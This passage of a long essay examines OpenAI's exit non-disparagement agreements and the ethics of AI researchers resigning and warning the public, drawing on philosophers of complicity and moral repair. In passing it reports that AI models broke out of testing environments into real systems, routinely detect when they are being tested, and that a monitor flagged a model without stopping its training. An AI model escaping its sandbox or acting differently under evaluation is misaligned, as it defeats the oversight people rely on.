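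OpenAI told the *New York Times* in July that it appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they had not led to his dismissal. It also disputed his description of its security. His account and the company's could both be partly true, since an employer with a real complaint about a leak may punish it more severely when the employee has already gone over management's head. Only OpenAI's internal records could show how much the memo contributed to his dismissal.

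### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI employees received much of their pay as equity units in the company. Because OpenAI is private, they could not sell these on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets staff sell to investors. People in Silicon Valley generally regard vested equity as theirs, as much as the salary already in their bank accounts.

Former OpenAI employees would lose their vested equity units unless they signed a general release within 60 days of leaving, according to the incorporation documents of the company that held the equity. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job, so an employee who noticed this condition when she joined would have had little reason to expect a ban on criticism.

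Vox obtained hundreds of pages of OpenAI's documents in May 2024. In one letter, the company told a departing employee that she had to sign a release within 60 days to keep her units. The release came with a shorter deadline, and in two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to study the papers, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative replied that not signing could affect the equity and that this was "true for everyone".

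The release contained much more than a promise not to sue. The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reproduces its main terms:

- The employee agreed not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to anyone, in a manner reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. This had no end date, and a statement can be disparaging even if it is true.
- She agreed to keep the terms of the agreement confidential "now and forever", so she could not explain why she was silent.
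- If she broke these promises, she would be liable for all the damages that OpenAI might incur, without any upper limit.

In return she got nothing new. What OpenAI offered her for signing was the equity that she had already earned.

Most of the former employees gave in. After one refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead warned him that he would not be eligible to take part in future tender offers. Someone who can never sell their shares in a private company may own millions of dollars on paper and be unable to spend any of it.

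| What the leaver did | Vested equity | Freedom to criticise |
|---|---|---|
| Signed and kept quiet | Kept it | Gave it up for life |
| Signed, then criticised | Could lose it, and could owe unlimited damages | Had it only by breaking the agreement |
| Refused to sign | Could lose it or be unable to sell it | Kept it, apart from confidential information |

### What Kokotajlo expected to lose

Kokotajlo refused to sign. He wrote on a forum that the equity he had given up was hard to value but would probably have been at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and he later confirmed that this total included the equity. TIME later put the equity at about $2 million. If both figures are right, the family would have had about $350,000 left.

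He explained that he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI, though he was not yet sure what he would say and was a bit scared of media attention. Even after his refusal, he could criticise the company only without disclosing its secrets, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined.

OpenAI later told former staff that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed, so by its account he did not lose the units. But when he made his decision, he had the company's written warning and no way of knowing that it would withdraw the threat a few weeks later. What he was willing to give up in order to speak has to be judged by what he could reasonably expect at the time.

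### How the company responded

The Vox reporter Kelsey Piper broke the story on 17 May 2024, three days after Sutskever announced his departure. Willison, who writes a popular blog about programming and AI, quoted its central passage, in which Piper described the lifetime ban on criticism and reported that even acknowledging the agreement breached it.

Altman replied on X the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been there since 2019 and that the company had noticed it only about a month before.

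Piper's second article, on 22 May, made these statements difficult to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day rule. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed incorporation documents that gave the company broad power to take back equity or prevent its sale. Altman's signature proves only that he had the opportunity to know, since a chief executive signs many long documents and may not read every clause. The case against Kwon is stronger, because the letter he signed was short and the threat was its main point. Altman's claim that OpenAI had never taken back equity is also compatible with the warning about tender offers, because preventing people from selling their units does not cancel them.

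The company then gave way quickly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May it told former employees it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual provision also bars the company from criticising the employee. Ordinary staff with a week to sign a standard form were unlikely to have negotiated one. Senior people with lawyers were more likely to have done so, and their criticism would often tell the public the most.

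On 1 July one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a complaint they had filed against OpenAI. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that they thought the company's practices discouraged people from exercising their right to speak up. An SEC rule forbids companies to obstruct reports of possible securities violations. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for such reports, required the company's consent before an employee gave confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff waive the rewards Congress created for whistleblowers. They asked for enforcement even if OpenAI had already changed its contracts. The SEC did this in 2015, when it sanctioned the contractor KBR over a confidentiality statement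 although KBR had agreed to correct it.

On 22 July five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to commit to removing any other provision that could punish critics, naming tender offers as an example. They also asked whether the company would honour its promise of computing power for safety research, citing a press report that it never had. Kwon replied on 31 July and, according to NDTV, promised not to enforce non-disparagement agreements, except mutual ones, and stood by the 20 per cent computing commitment. On 1 August Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who had campaigned for whistleblowers for years, asked for copies of the revised agreements. OpenAI's spokesperson said in a statement printed by the Press Herald (2024) that the company had voided the provisions for all current and former employees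 in May, but did not mention the exception for mutual agreements.

A week later, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) asked whether OpenAI's employee handbook or a signed agreement would govern if the two conflicted. The handbook now assured staff that they could report concerns to any government agency. The question mattered to anyone who had signed the old release, because the release was a contract and a handbook is a statement of company policy.

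### A price on speaking after leaving

An employee who resigned from OpenAI and kept quiet lost nothing, so the agreements put the whole price on voice from without.

An employee who believes she has been complicit in imposing an unjustified risk can stop contributing by resigning. But if she signs an agreement not to criticise the lab, she can hardly help to prevent the harm by warning the public, because a warning would damage the lab's reputation. The agreement also makes it harder for her to answer for her past work. If that includes publicly admitting what was wrong with three years of work, she cannot do so without also criticising the lab that directed it.

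The timing of the demand made it more effective. A departing employee has only days to decide what a lifelong freedom to speak is worth to her, and she may have nothing to say yet. Suppose her equity is worth $2 million, and she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that she will one day have something important to tell the public. If she compares expected values, she should refuse to sign only if speaking on that occasion would be worth more than $20 million to her. Hardly anyone would refuse on those terms, especially as the public would benefit from the warning while her own family would lose the equity. Kokotajlo did not know what he would want to say either. He refused, probably because he did not think he should sell his future judgement.

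The secrecy clause made the agreements harder to challenge, because current employees could not learn from former ones what terms they would face on leaving, and outsiders could easily mistake former employees' silence for satisfaction. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that over 500 people might have signed, some of whom had gone on to senior jobs in AI policy and in testing models for safety. It proposed that former employees who were free to speak should say so publicly, so that others' silence would become informative. The idea came from the "warrant canary", a notice on a company's website that it has never received a secret government order, which the company takes down if it receives one.

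After OpenAI emailed one former employee to release him from his non-disparagement clause, he noticed that he was still barred from acknowledging that the clause had ever existed. He asked for permission to mention it, and the company agreed. Another former employee pointed out that her agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both parties, so she did not know whether an informal email was legally binding.

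How much criticism the agreements prevented is uncertain. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the post interpreted one clause too broadly. The woman who doubted the email's legal force now worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. When she signed, she had assumed that the agreement could not cover true and reasonable statements. She could not recall the financial penalty ever affecting her decisions, and thought that three other things held back criticism more: ordinary confidentiality agreements, the informal power of labs to make life harder for critics and their friends, and researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts. However, these accounts come from people willing to discuss the matter publicly, and the people most frightened by the agreements were the least likely to do so.

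### Whether signing adds to complicity

Signing the agreement is a separate act from the earlier work, and it can make an employee complicit in a second wrong. The lab's original wrong, if there is one, is exposing everyone to an unjustified risk. The agreements helped the company avoid hearing about that risk from the people who knew most about it. An employee who signed contributed to this, and she knew that others were contributing too, because the company had said the requirement applied to everyone. On Kutz's account, that is probably enough to make her accountable, even if her own silence made no difference.

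Lepora and Goodin's account gives a more graded answer, in which pressure reduces a signer's responsibility without removing it. Losing most of a family's savings is a serious threat, and seven days is too short to get good legal advice. Still, a signer was not in the position of the bank teller with a gun to his head. Kokotajlo's refusal proves that refusing was possible, but not that everyone could have been expected to refuse. An employee with a sick child and no savings had a much better excuse than one who had already sold several million dollars' worth of shares.

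The signer's knowledge matters even more. Two people might leave in the same week and sign the same agreement. One worked on billing software and has no particular view about the company's safety, so she gives up something she would probably never have used. The other knows that her team cut short the tests on a new model to meet a launch date. She receives $2 million for giving up her ability to warn people who have a claim to be warned. If she had a duty to warn the public, signing does not end it, and she is also responsible for making herself less able to fulfill it.

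Some people have defended taking the money. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's refusal, one reader asked whether his freedom to speak would do more good than the same sum given to charity. It is a fair question, and the METR researcher had made a legally binding pledge in 2021 to donate 80 per cent of her OpenAI equity. On $2 million that would be $1.6 million, enough to pay several safety researchers for some years. The argument may well succeed if the signer gives the money away and has little to tell the public. It is weaker if the signer has important evidence, because donations cannot replace what they have promised not to share.

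A signer who later takes a job overseeing AI companies has a further problem. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* argued that the public can hardly trust evaluators or regulators who are legally bound not to criticise a company they oversee. A commenter pointed out that such people usually avoid public criticism anyway, to be seen as impartial. But an official who holds back for that reason can speak up when the facts require it, while one who has signed the agreement would face a penalty for doing so. She should at least tell the people who rely on her judgement that the agreement exists, but the agreement forbade her to reveal that.

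### Whether the promise binds

Whether someone who signed an agreement not to criticize a company may break it depends partly on how the company got her to sign. David Hume compared a wounded man who promises money to a surgeon for treating him with a man who promises money to a robber. Both promise out of desperate need, but most people think only the promise to the surgeon is binding. Hume explained the difference by the public interest, since everyone benefits if surgeons can rely on being paid, while enforcing promises to robbers would benefit only robbers.

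OpenAI was not a robber, so the comparison requires a way to tell pressure that undermines a promise from ordinary hard bargaining. Robert Nozick's 1969 essay *Coercion* proposes one. Roughly, a proposal is an offer if it would make the person better off than she would be in the normal course of events, and a threat if refusing it would make her worse off. A company that gives a departing employee three extra months' pay in exchange for not criticising it is making an offer, whatever one thinks of it. If it tells her to sign or lose what she has already earned, it is making a threat.

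OpenAI's best reply is that her equity was conditional from the start. Its documents had always made vested units depend on a release, and she accepted those terms when she took the job. But she had agreed to sign a release of claims, and years later OpenAI presented her with a lifetime ban on criticism that nobody had mentioned. She had not accepted that condition, so in the normal course of events she would have signed an ordinary release and kept her units, and OpenAI was threatening to depart from that.

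Even if the company applied no pressure, there is a second reason to doubt that the promise binds. Two people cannot cancel a third person's rights by agreeing with each other. If the public has a claim to know about a serious danger, a contract between the lab and its former engineer does not remove that claim. At most, the contract gives her a reason for silence that has to be weighed against the claim.

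These arguments apply to the promise not to criticise, but much less to the confidentiality agreement that an employee signs when she starts work. She accepts that agreement freely, before she has anything to lose, and it protects things that a lab may have good reason to keep secret, such as security measures or methods that could make dangerous models easier to build. An engineer who considers herself free to call her former employer reckless is not therefore free to publish its source code. The METR researcher had a reason to keep even a doubtful promise, because she wanted labs to trust her with confidential information and would have found it difficult to test their models without that trust. For her, breaking her word over a minor criticism would not have been worth it.

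Signing is worse if the employee already intends to break the agreement. If the equity was rightfully hers, she takes nothing from the company by deceiving it. But she loses some credibility, because a lab trying to discredit her later warning can point out that she never meant to keep her promise. Refusing openly, as Kokotajlo did, avoids this problem but costs far more.

After May 2024, most signers had less reason to keep their promise not to criticise OpenAI, because the company announced that it had released them from it. Some of its emails released the recipient outright, but in others OpenAI said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. That is weaker than a release, because the company could change its mind. Even so, it would be odd for a signer to feel obliged to keep a promise that the company had publicly apologised for demanding. The mutual agreements are again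 the exception. Both sides gave something up in those, so the employee has a stronger reason to keep her word, although the public's claims still weigh against it.

### After the withdrawal

Former staff spoke more openly afterwards. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve former employees asked a federal judge for permission to submit their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of the exit agreements. Several people who resigned from frontier labs in 2026 also publicly gave their reasons.

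OpenAI was not the only lab to use such clauses. In mid-2024 a commenter on the forum LessWrong said that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees for secret promises not to criticise it. An Anthropic co-founder replied that its standard severance agreements, and some contracts outside the United States, had included non-disparagement terms. He added that the company had never tied them to vested equity, was removing them, and would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns. By Nozick's test, a clause attached to severance pay is an offer, so it is less troubling than OpenAI's threat, but the public is just as uninformed if the employee accepts. A researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and Google described his agreement with Google's parent company, Alphabet, as a much more ordinary, time-limited promise not to recruit former colleagues.

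These changes were mainly promises the companies made under public pressure. Since January 2026, California law has also barred frontier model developers from making contracts that stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. The law protects reports to officials and within the company, but gives no general right to tell the public. A former employee of a frontier lab in 2026 is therefore much freer to give her opinion of it than she would have been in early 2024. But if her opinion rests on something she saw at work, her confidentiality agreement may still prevent her from giving the evidence.

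## What resignation ends and what it leaves in place

By 2026 a researcher at a frontier lab could usually resign and criticise the company without risking her earned equity. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, did so on 8 September that year, and his post drew more than 100 million views within days. He had stopped working on something he thought could kill everyone and had warned the public about it. But the labs kept the results of his research, and he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

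### When leaving stops the contribution

Resignation ends an employee's contribution on her last day, unless she resumes it elsewhere. Before then, an engineer who has given notice normally writes up her methods, hands over unfinished experiments and helps train a successor. The lab then keeps knowledge that only she had, so a generous handover may help it more than another month of ordinary work. If she thinks the work is wrong, she has a reason to do only what her contract requires.

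If the lab needs four months to find and train someone equally able, it loses four months of one engineer's work when she resigns, and then her successor does the job. On Gardner's account, she still answers for the methods of hers that he keeps using, but not for everything he does merely because he replaced her.

Moving to a competitor is a harder case. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before he resigned, and spent three years researching how to train AI models at the two companies (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He specialised in pre-training, the stage at which a model acquires general abilities from a very large amount of text. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Axios' *Scoop*, so most of his contribution was to OpenAI.

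Whether moving to another lab ends an employee's complicity depends on what she thinks is wrong. If she objects to one company's carelessness, moving to a more careful competitor ends her part in it, and Jan Leike could argue this when he went from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. But if she objects to the race between the labs, she still contributes to it after changing employers, because progress at either company puts pressure on the other.

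Coxon came to believe that the race itself was wrong. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected any rival to be less responsible. If he is right, his move from OpenAI to Anthropic did not take him out of the race, though he may not have thought so at the time. An employee can guard against the same mistake by checking whether her reasons for leaving one job are also reasons to refuse the next.

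### What stays at the lab

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Almost all of today's AI systems build on the kind of neural-network research he did for decades, and Ilya Sutskever was one of his students. He could not withdraw his published methods or what he had taught by resigning. He told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have".

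That was Viktor Bout's excuse for selling weapons, and it works no better for a scientist. Hinton has a stronger defence, that he did not know for most of his career. He had believed that general AI was decades away, as Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Lepora and Goodin would probably excuse his ignorance, since hardly anyone in the 1980s could have known better. People who joined a frontier lab after Hinton's warning made headlines around the world cannot easily use this defence.

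Philosophers of moral repair ask what people owe after doing wrong. Margaret Urban Walker, in *Moral Repair* (2006), describes tasks that include accepting responsibility, acknowledging the harm to the victims and restoring trust in the standards the wrongdoer broke. Linda Radzik, in *Making Amends* (2009), argues that wrongdoers have to become better people, communicate respectfully with their victims and repair the harm as far as they can.

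These accounts fit best when a wrong has identifiable victims. Someone who helped expose everyone to a risk would have to apologise to eight billion people, none of whom has yet suffered the catastrophe she fears. But repair is easier in one way, because the harm might still be prevented. A mechanic who discovers that he fitted faulty brakes to fifty cars owes the drivers a warning as well as regret. If he reaches them all before they crash, he has repaired most of the wrong.

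For the engineer, too, repairing past work and preventing future harm will often require the same acts. But her past gives her a stronger duty than a bystander has, and a reason to begin with the things she built and understands best.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October 2026 is an example. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the safety team's work on transparency. By his own account, which the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026) translated, he led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy for measuring and guarding against severe risks from its models. He also oversaw the safety reports for twelve major releases. These documents remained in use or on the public record after he left, and outsiders had relied on them as evidence that OpenAI was being careful.

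Robinson then wrote in an essay in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He had a special reason to publish this opinion, since readers could otherwise take his reports as his assurance that the company was careful enough. If he now thinks that any of the twelve reports were too reassuring, he could correct the record most fully by saying which ones and why.

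Technical work is harder to correct in this way. A pre-training researcher cannot take an efficient training method out of use by publishing an essay. She can admit her part in developing it, explain what it made possible as far as her confidentiality agreement allows, and work on making the resulting models easier to control or test. None of this undoes her contribution, and her complicity may never fully end if her methods are still in use.

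### Keeping the shares

A person who leaves a lab with valuable equity also has to decide whether she may keep it. In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), the political theorist Daniel Butt argued that people can owe something to the victims of an injustice they benefited from but did not cause. He reasoned that someone who condemns an injustice but refuses to give up anything she gained from it does not take her own condemnation seriously. Norbert Anwander, in *Contributing and Benefiting* (2005), doubted that a benefit creates such a duty by itself, and put more weight on whether the person contributes to the injustice.

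An engineer who knowingly contributed has a duty on either view. The views differ over the shares she earned before she had reason to doubt the work, and over what happens to their value after she leaves.

The value of equity, unlike salary, depends on what the company does next. Suppose an engineer resigns with shares worth $2 million when investors value the lab at $250 billion. If the lab later goes public at $1 trillion, and has not diluted her stake by issuing new shares, her shares will be worth $8 million. Other people will have made the additional $6 million for her after she resigned, perhaps by launching the products she objected to. Nolan reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of more than $1 trillion when it went public, and that Anthropic's could approach $2 trillion.

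If the engineer gives her shares back to the company, she makes the remaining shareholders slightly richer, which is a strange way to make up for a wrong she blames on the company. If she sells them, she no longer profits from the lab's future conduct, but she keeps what she gained from its past conduct. Goodin, Lepora's co-author, argued in *Disgorging the Fruits of Historical Wrongdoing* (2013) that people should give up wrongful gains even if nobody can identify whom to return them to. On this view, she could sell her shares and spend the money on reducing the risk, for instance by paying for independent testing of AI models.

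She can justify keeping some of the shares, perhaps a comfortable amount, but not $8 million in a company that she says is endangering everyone. Much of a lab's value comes from products that help people write software or look up information, and a fair wage for that work is not tainted. Only the part of her gain that comes from imposing the unjustified risk is tainted, and nobody can calculate that part. Resigners may also need money to live on while they do unpaid work that the labs dislike.

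Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up that equity made it hard to dismiss his warning as an advertisement for Anthropic's technology. But he gave up only a future gain from four months of work, and he still held equity in OpenAI, where he had done most of his work. If his accusation against OpenAI is true, Butt and Goodin would ask him about the OpenAI equity.

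His OpenAI shares do not make the accusation less credible, because he stood to lose money if investors believed him. He also attacked OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, in the same sentence, so the shares are unlikely to have motivated the attack on Anthropic.

After Robinson's essay, the Chinese technology outlet ifanr (2026) reported that some readers wanted a rule requiring anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. One person on the forum Hacker News joked that such writers had made enough money from AI to speak freely about it. The joke has no bearing on whether the warning is accurate, but disclosing the shares would help readers judge the writer's motives. It would also help the writer, since admitting what one gained is part of answering for it.

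### Leaving quietly and leaving in protest

Most people who resign on principle never say so. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), the political scientist Edward Weisband and the lawyer Thomas Franck studied several hundred senior American officials who resigned between 1900 and 1970. Fewer than one in ten protested publicly. The rest, including many who strongly disagreed with the policy they had been carrying out, left with the usual exchange of polite letters.

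Weisband and Franck, like Thomson, pointed out that an American official who resigns has no seat in Parliament to return to. He goes back to a law firm, a company or a university, whose leaders value people who can work in a team. Those who protested seldom held comparable office again. Weisband and Franck's remedy was "ethical autonomy", the willingness to act on one's own judgement of what is right even when this means breaking with the team.

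Resigning silently can do harm even when the person means none. When an official who objects to his employer's conduct leaves "to spend more time with his family", the public may assume he had no objection, and his colleagues learn that people with objections keep them private. But someone who leaves silently can still speak out later.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and left at the end of 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up. To satisfy the security officers, he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. About eight months later, the United States bombed Hiroshima. Rotblat then turned to the medical uses of radiation and helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash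 in 1995. His half-century of work after the war was a form of repair, but it began too late to affect the decision to use the bomb.

Employees of today's labs have an advantage that Weisband and Franck's officials lacked. Anyone can publish a resignation letter online, and journalists are eager to report it. The best-known leavers have used this freedom in very different ways:

| Who left | Objection | What they did or asked for |
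|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | The dangers of AI in general | Said he had left in order to speak freely |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | Planned to write and study poetry |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Adverts in ChatGPT could be used to manipulate people | Set out her reasons in a newspaper essay |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic are racing towards systems nobody can control | Asked other staff to rethink their work |
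| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | A culture of launching products quickly and fixing problems later | Asked labs to copy the safety practices of nuclear plants and airports |

Hinton said he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. He was not protesting against Google, which he said at the time had acted very responsibly, so his warning gave nobody a reason to put pressure on the company in particular. The warning did help to make the subject respectable, because he had more authority in the field than almost anyone else.

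Sharma had led Anthropic's research team on safeguards against misuse. According to a news report reposted on the forum libretechni.ca, his resignation letter mentioned AI, bioweapons and the state of the wider world, and he said he would move back to Britain and "become invisible". He was free to do so. If his research made Anthropic's models safer, he may have had little complicity to end, and the duty to help prevent a harm does not require anyone to work on it for life. But his letter was hard to use as a warning because it did not explain what Anthropic should do differently.

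Hitzig resigned in the same week over a much narrower concern, and in Hirschman's terms she combined exit with precise voice. In an essay for the *New York Times*, she warned that advertising in ChatGPT created "potential for manipulating users in ways we don't have the tools to understand", as quoted in Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026). This danger is modest compared with human extinction, but it concerned a decision that OpenAI had only just made and could reverse. A regulator could investigate it, and users who agreed with her could switch to another chatbot.

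### What Coxon alleged

Coxon began his post by writing that the developers of AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all" before the decade is out, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that is far more capable than people and can make itself even more capable, and that they were "gambling with our lives". He predicted systems that could hack anything and acquire real power and resources. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

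He did not accuse either company of breaking a law or hiding a test result. When Axios interviewed him the next day, he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, which makes the tests harder to trust. He thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and of China was helping people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead.

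His post was a public warning, since its main claims did not depend on any secret, although Axios called him a whistleblower. He therefore did not have to break a promise of confidentiality to write it, but his account is harder to check than a leaked document would be. His admission about Anthropic is evidence of his honesty, as someone who wanted to do the company as much damage as possible would have left it out. It also shows that he objects to the project as a whole, which he thinks exposes everyone to an unjustified risk even if everyone working on it follows the rules. A reader who considers the project justified will find little in his post to change her mind, apart from how frightened people close to the work are.

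Two Anthropic researchers publicly confirmed parts of his account within hours, while staying in their jobs, and a third called it broadly accurate. Their statements showed the public that he had not invented his description of his colleagues' beliefs, which a single resigner could not have shown alone.

A common complaint was that the post frightened people without telling them what to do. A reporter who covers AI every day wrote in Fortune (2026) of being tired of such warnings. Coxon did have a proposal. According to CTech, he argued that preventing a global race might eventually require extraordinary measures, including a temporary ban on improving what models can do. The reporter still has a point, because few of the people who saw the post could do much about a global ban.

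### How far the warning travelled

By Lichtenberg's figures, Leike's very similar post in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma's letter reached about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days, and Fortune later reported more than 150 million. Leike had been far more senior than Coxon, so seniority does not explain the gap.

Lichtenberg attributes the spread of Coxon's warning mostly to timing. By September 2026 many Americans had turned against the data centres that AI companies were building, and 64 per cent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them quickly was not a good thing. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained access to real computer systems. Lichtenberg also cites the availability cascade, an idea from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal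 scholar Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible the more they hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

Coxon could not have counted on such an audience. Anyone who resigns publicly should expect a reach closer to Sharma's than to Coxon's, and most will reach far fewer people than either did. The duty to warn depends on what a person can reasonably expect to achieve, so the two men's virtue should not be compared by how many views their posts had, even though Coxon's had a hundred times as many.

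The post's effects are harder to establish than its reach. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and politicians in Britain were proposing a treaty on superintelligence and a ban on out-of-control models. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with bringing Cruz together with senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune on a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block catastrophically dangerous models. But the article appeared only four days after the post, which is very little time to draft and agree on a bill. The senators had probably started earlier, and the post may at most have hurried them.

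The day after the post, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, as Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. But Sanders was already working on the legislation, and Coxon gave him a good argument for it.

The clearest effect was in New York City, where Julie Menin, the speaker of the City Council, asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October about a package of AI bills. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo were also expected to testify. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were all sending representatives, three of them after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. Former employees would therefore be addressing lawmakers in front of their old employers,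 although a city council has limited power over companies of this size.

There is little sign that the post changed what the labs did. On the day it appeared, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Both companies had already paused some of their training to investigate the summer's incidents. In early October OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new version of its Astra model, but *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the cancellation to a failure in the company's own safety tests. By then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to slow down, and Sam Altman had backed him. Coxon may have contributed to that, but more than 1,100 lab employees had also asked the US government in July to support tools for slowing development,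 and they may have contributed too.

Robinson's essay, a few weeks later, gave a different kind of warning by describing how a safety process fails. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", releasing products and then fixing whatever went wrong. He argued that this method is bound to produce periodic failures, which grow as the systems do. In one incident he described, a monitoring system raised the alarm about a model but did not shut it down, and staff stopped the training by hand two and a half hours later. He wrote that, to his knowledge, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. The company replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

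Robinson's description of the problem is useful even to people who think his fears are exaggerated. A safety lead at another lab could immediately check whether an alarm there stops a training run automatically, and hire someone from the aviation industry to ask what else is missing. Robinson had concluded that the pressure for safety would have to come from outside the companies, which is also a reason for someone in his position to leave.

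### Working from outside

A single resignation letter attracts attention for about a week, but the duty to help prevent the harm may last much longer. Former OpenAI employees have done the most to organise.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, and its leaders were planning a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The former employees drew on inside knowledge that outside critics lacked to explain how much that control had mattered within the company, including to people deciding whether to work there. They argued that removing it would fundamentally violate OpenAI's mission. They could make this case from their memories and the company's published promises, without revealing technical secrets. By acting together with a lawyer, they also made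 it harder for OpenAI to present any one of them as a disgruntled individual.

That same month a group that included former employees, law professors and Hinton wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal authority over the restructuring. In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, saying it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Musk's lawsuit and many other critics had also opposed the original plan, so nobody can say how much the former employees contributed. But they had written to the officials OpenAI named, and no resignation letter has come as close to having a traceable effect.

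Some former employees build institutions instead. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research group that published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how rapid progress might go wrong. Vice President J. D. Vance said in 2025 that he had read it. According to Wallstreetcn, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment research, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation on 9 September 2026, along with the safety committee that has the final say on the company's safety decisions. He had left OpenAI more than five years earlier, and he returned with more formal authority over its releases than almost any employee has. Very few people will receive such an offer, but his case shows that leaving does not always end a person's influence.

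This work takes time and money, and sometimes expensive lawyers. Paying for it is one of the better uses of equity that a former employee does not feel entitled to keep.

### Whether resigning only keeps one's own hands clean

Critics of resignation say that it does more for the person who resigns than for anyone else. She can feel innocent, they argue, but the lab continues, a successor takes over, and the public is no safer. The successor may even be less careful, which is an argument for staying that needs separate treatment.

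Bernard Williams examined this kind of accusation in *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* (1976). He agreed that people can care about their own virtue in an unattractive way, like a man who is generous mainly because he enjoys thinking of himself as generous. But someone who refuses to do something because it would wrong other people is thinking about those people and what he would be doing to them. Refusing also keeps his hands clean, but that is not his reason. Williams also insisted that each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions, which our responsibility for what others do cannot simply outweigh. If the engineer believes that her work helps to endanger strangers, she may stop without first showing that her resignation will save them.

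This reply justifies stopping the work, but not staying silent about the reasons. In *Standing for Something* (1995), the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun objected to accounts of integrity, including Williams's, that make it a private matter of being true to oneself. She saw it as a social virtue that involves standing up for one's best judgement in front of others who are trying to work out the same question, because they need to hear it. By this standard, an engineer who concludes that her lab is endangering everyone, but leaves with a cheerful note about new adventures, has protected her conscience but has not acted with integrity. Robinson's essay meets Calhoun's standard well, since he offered his judgement to the people best able to use it.

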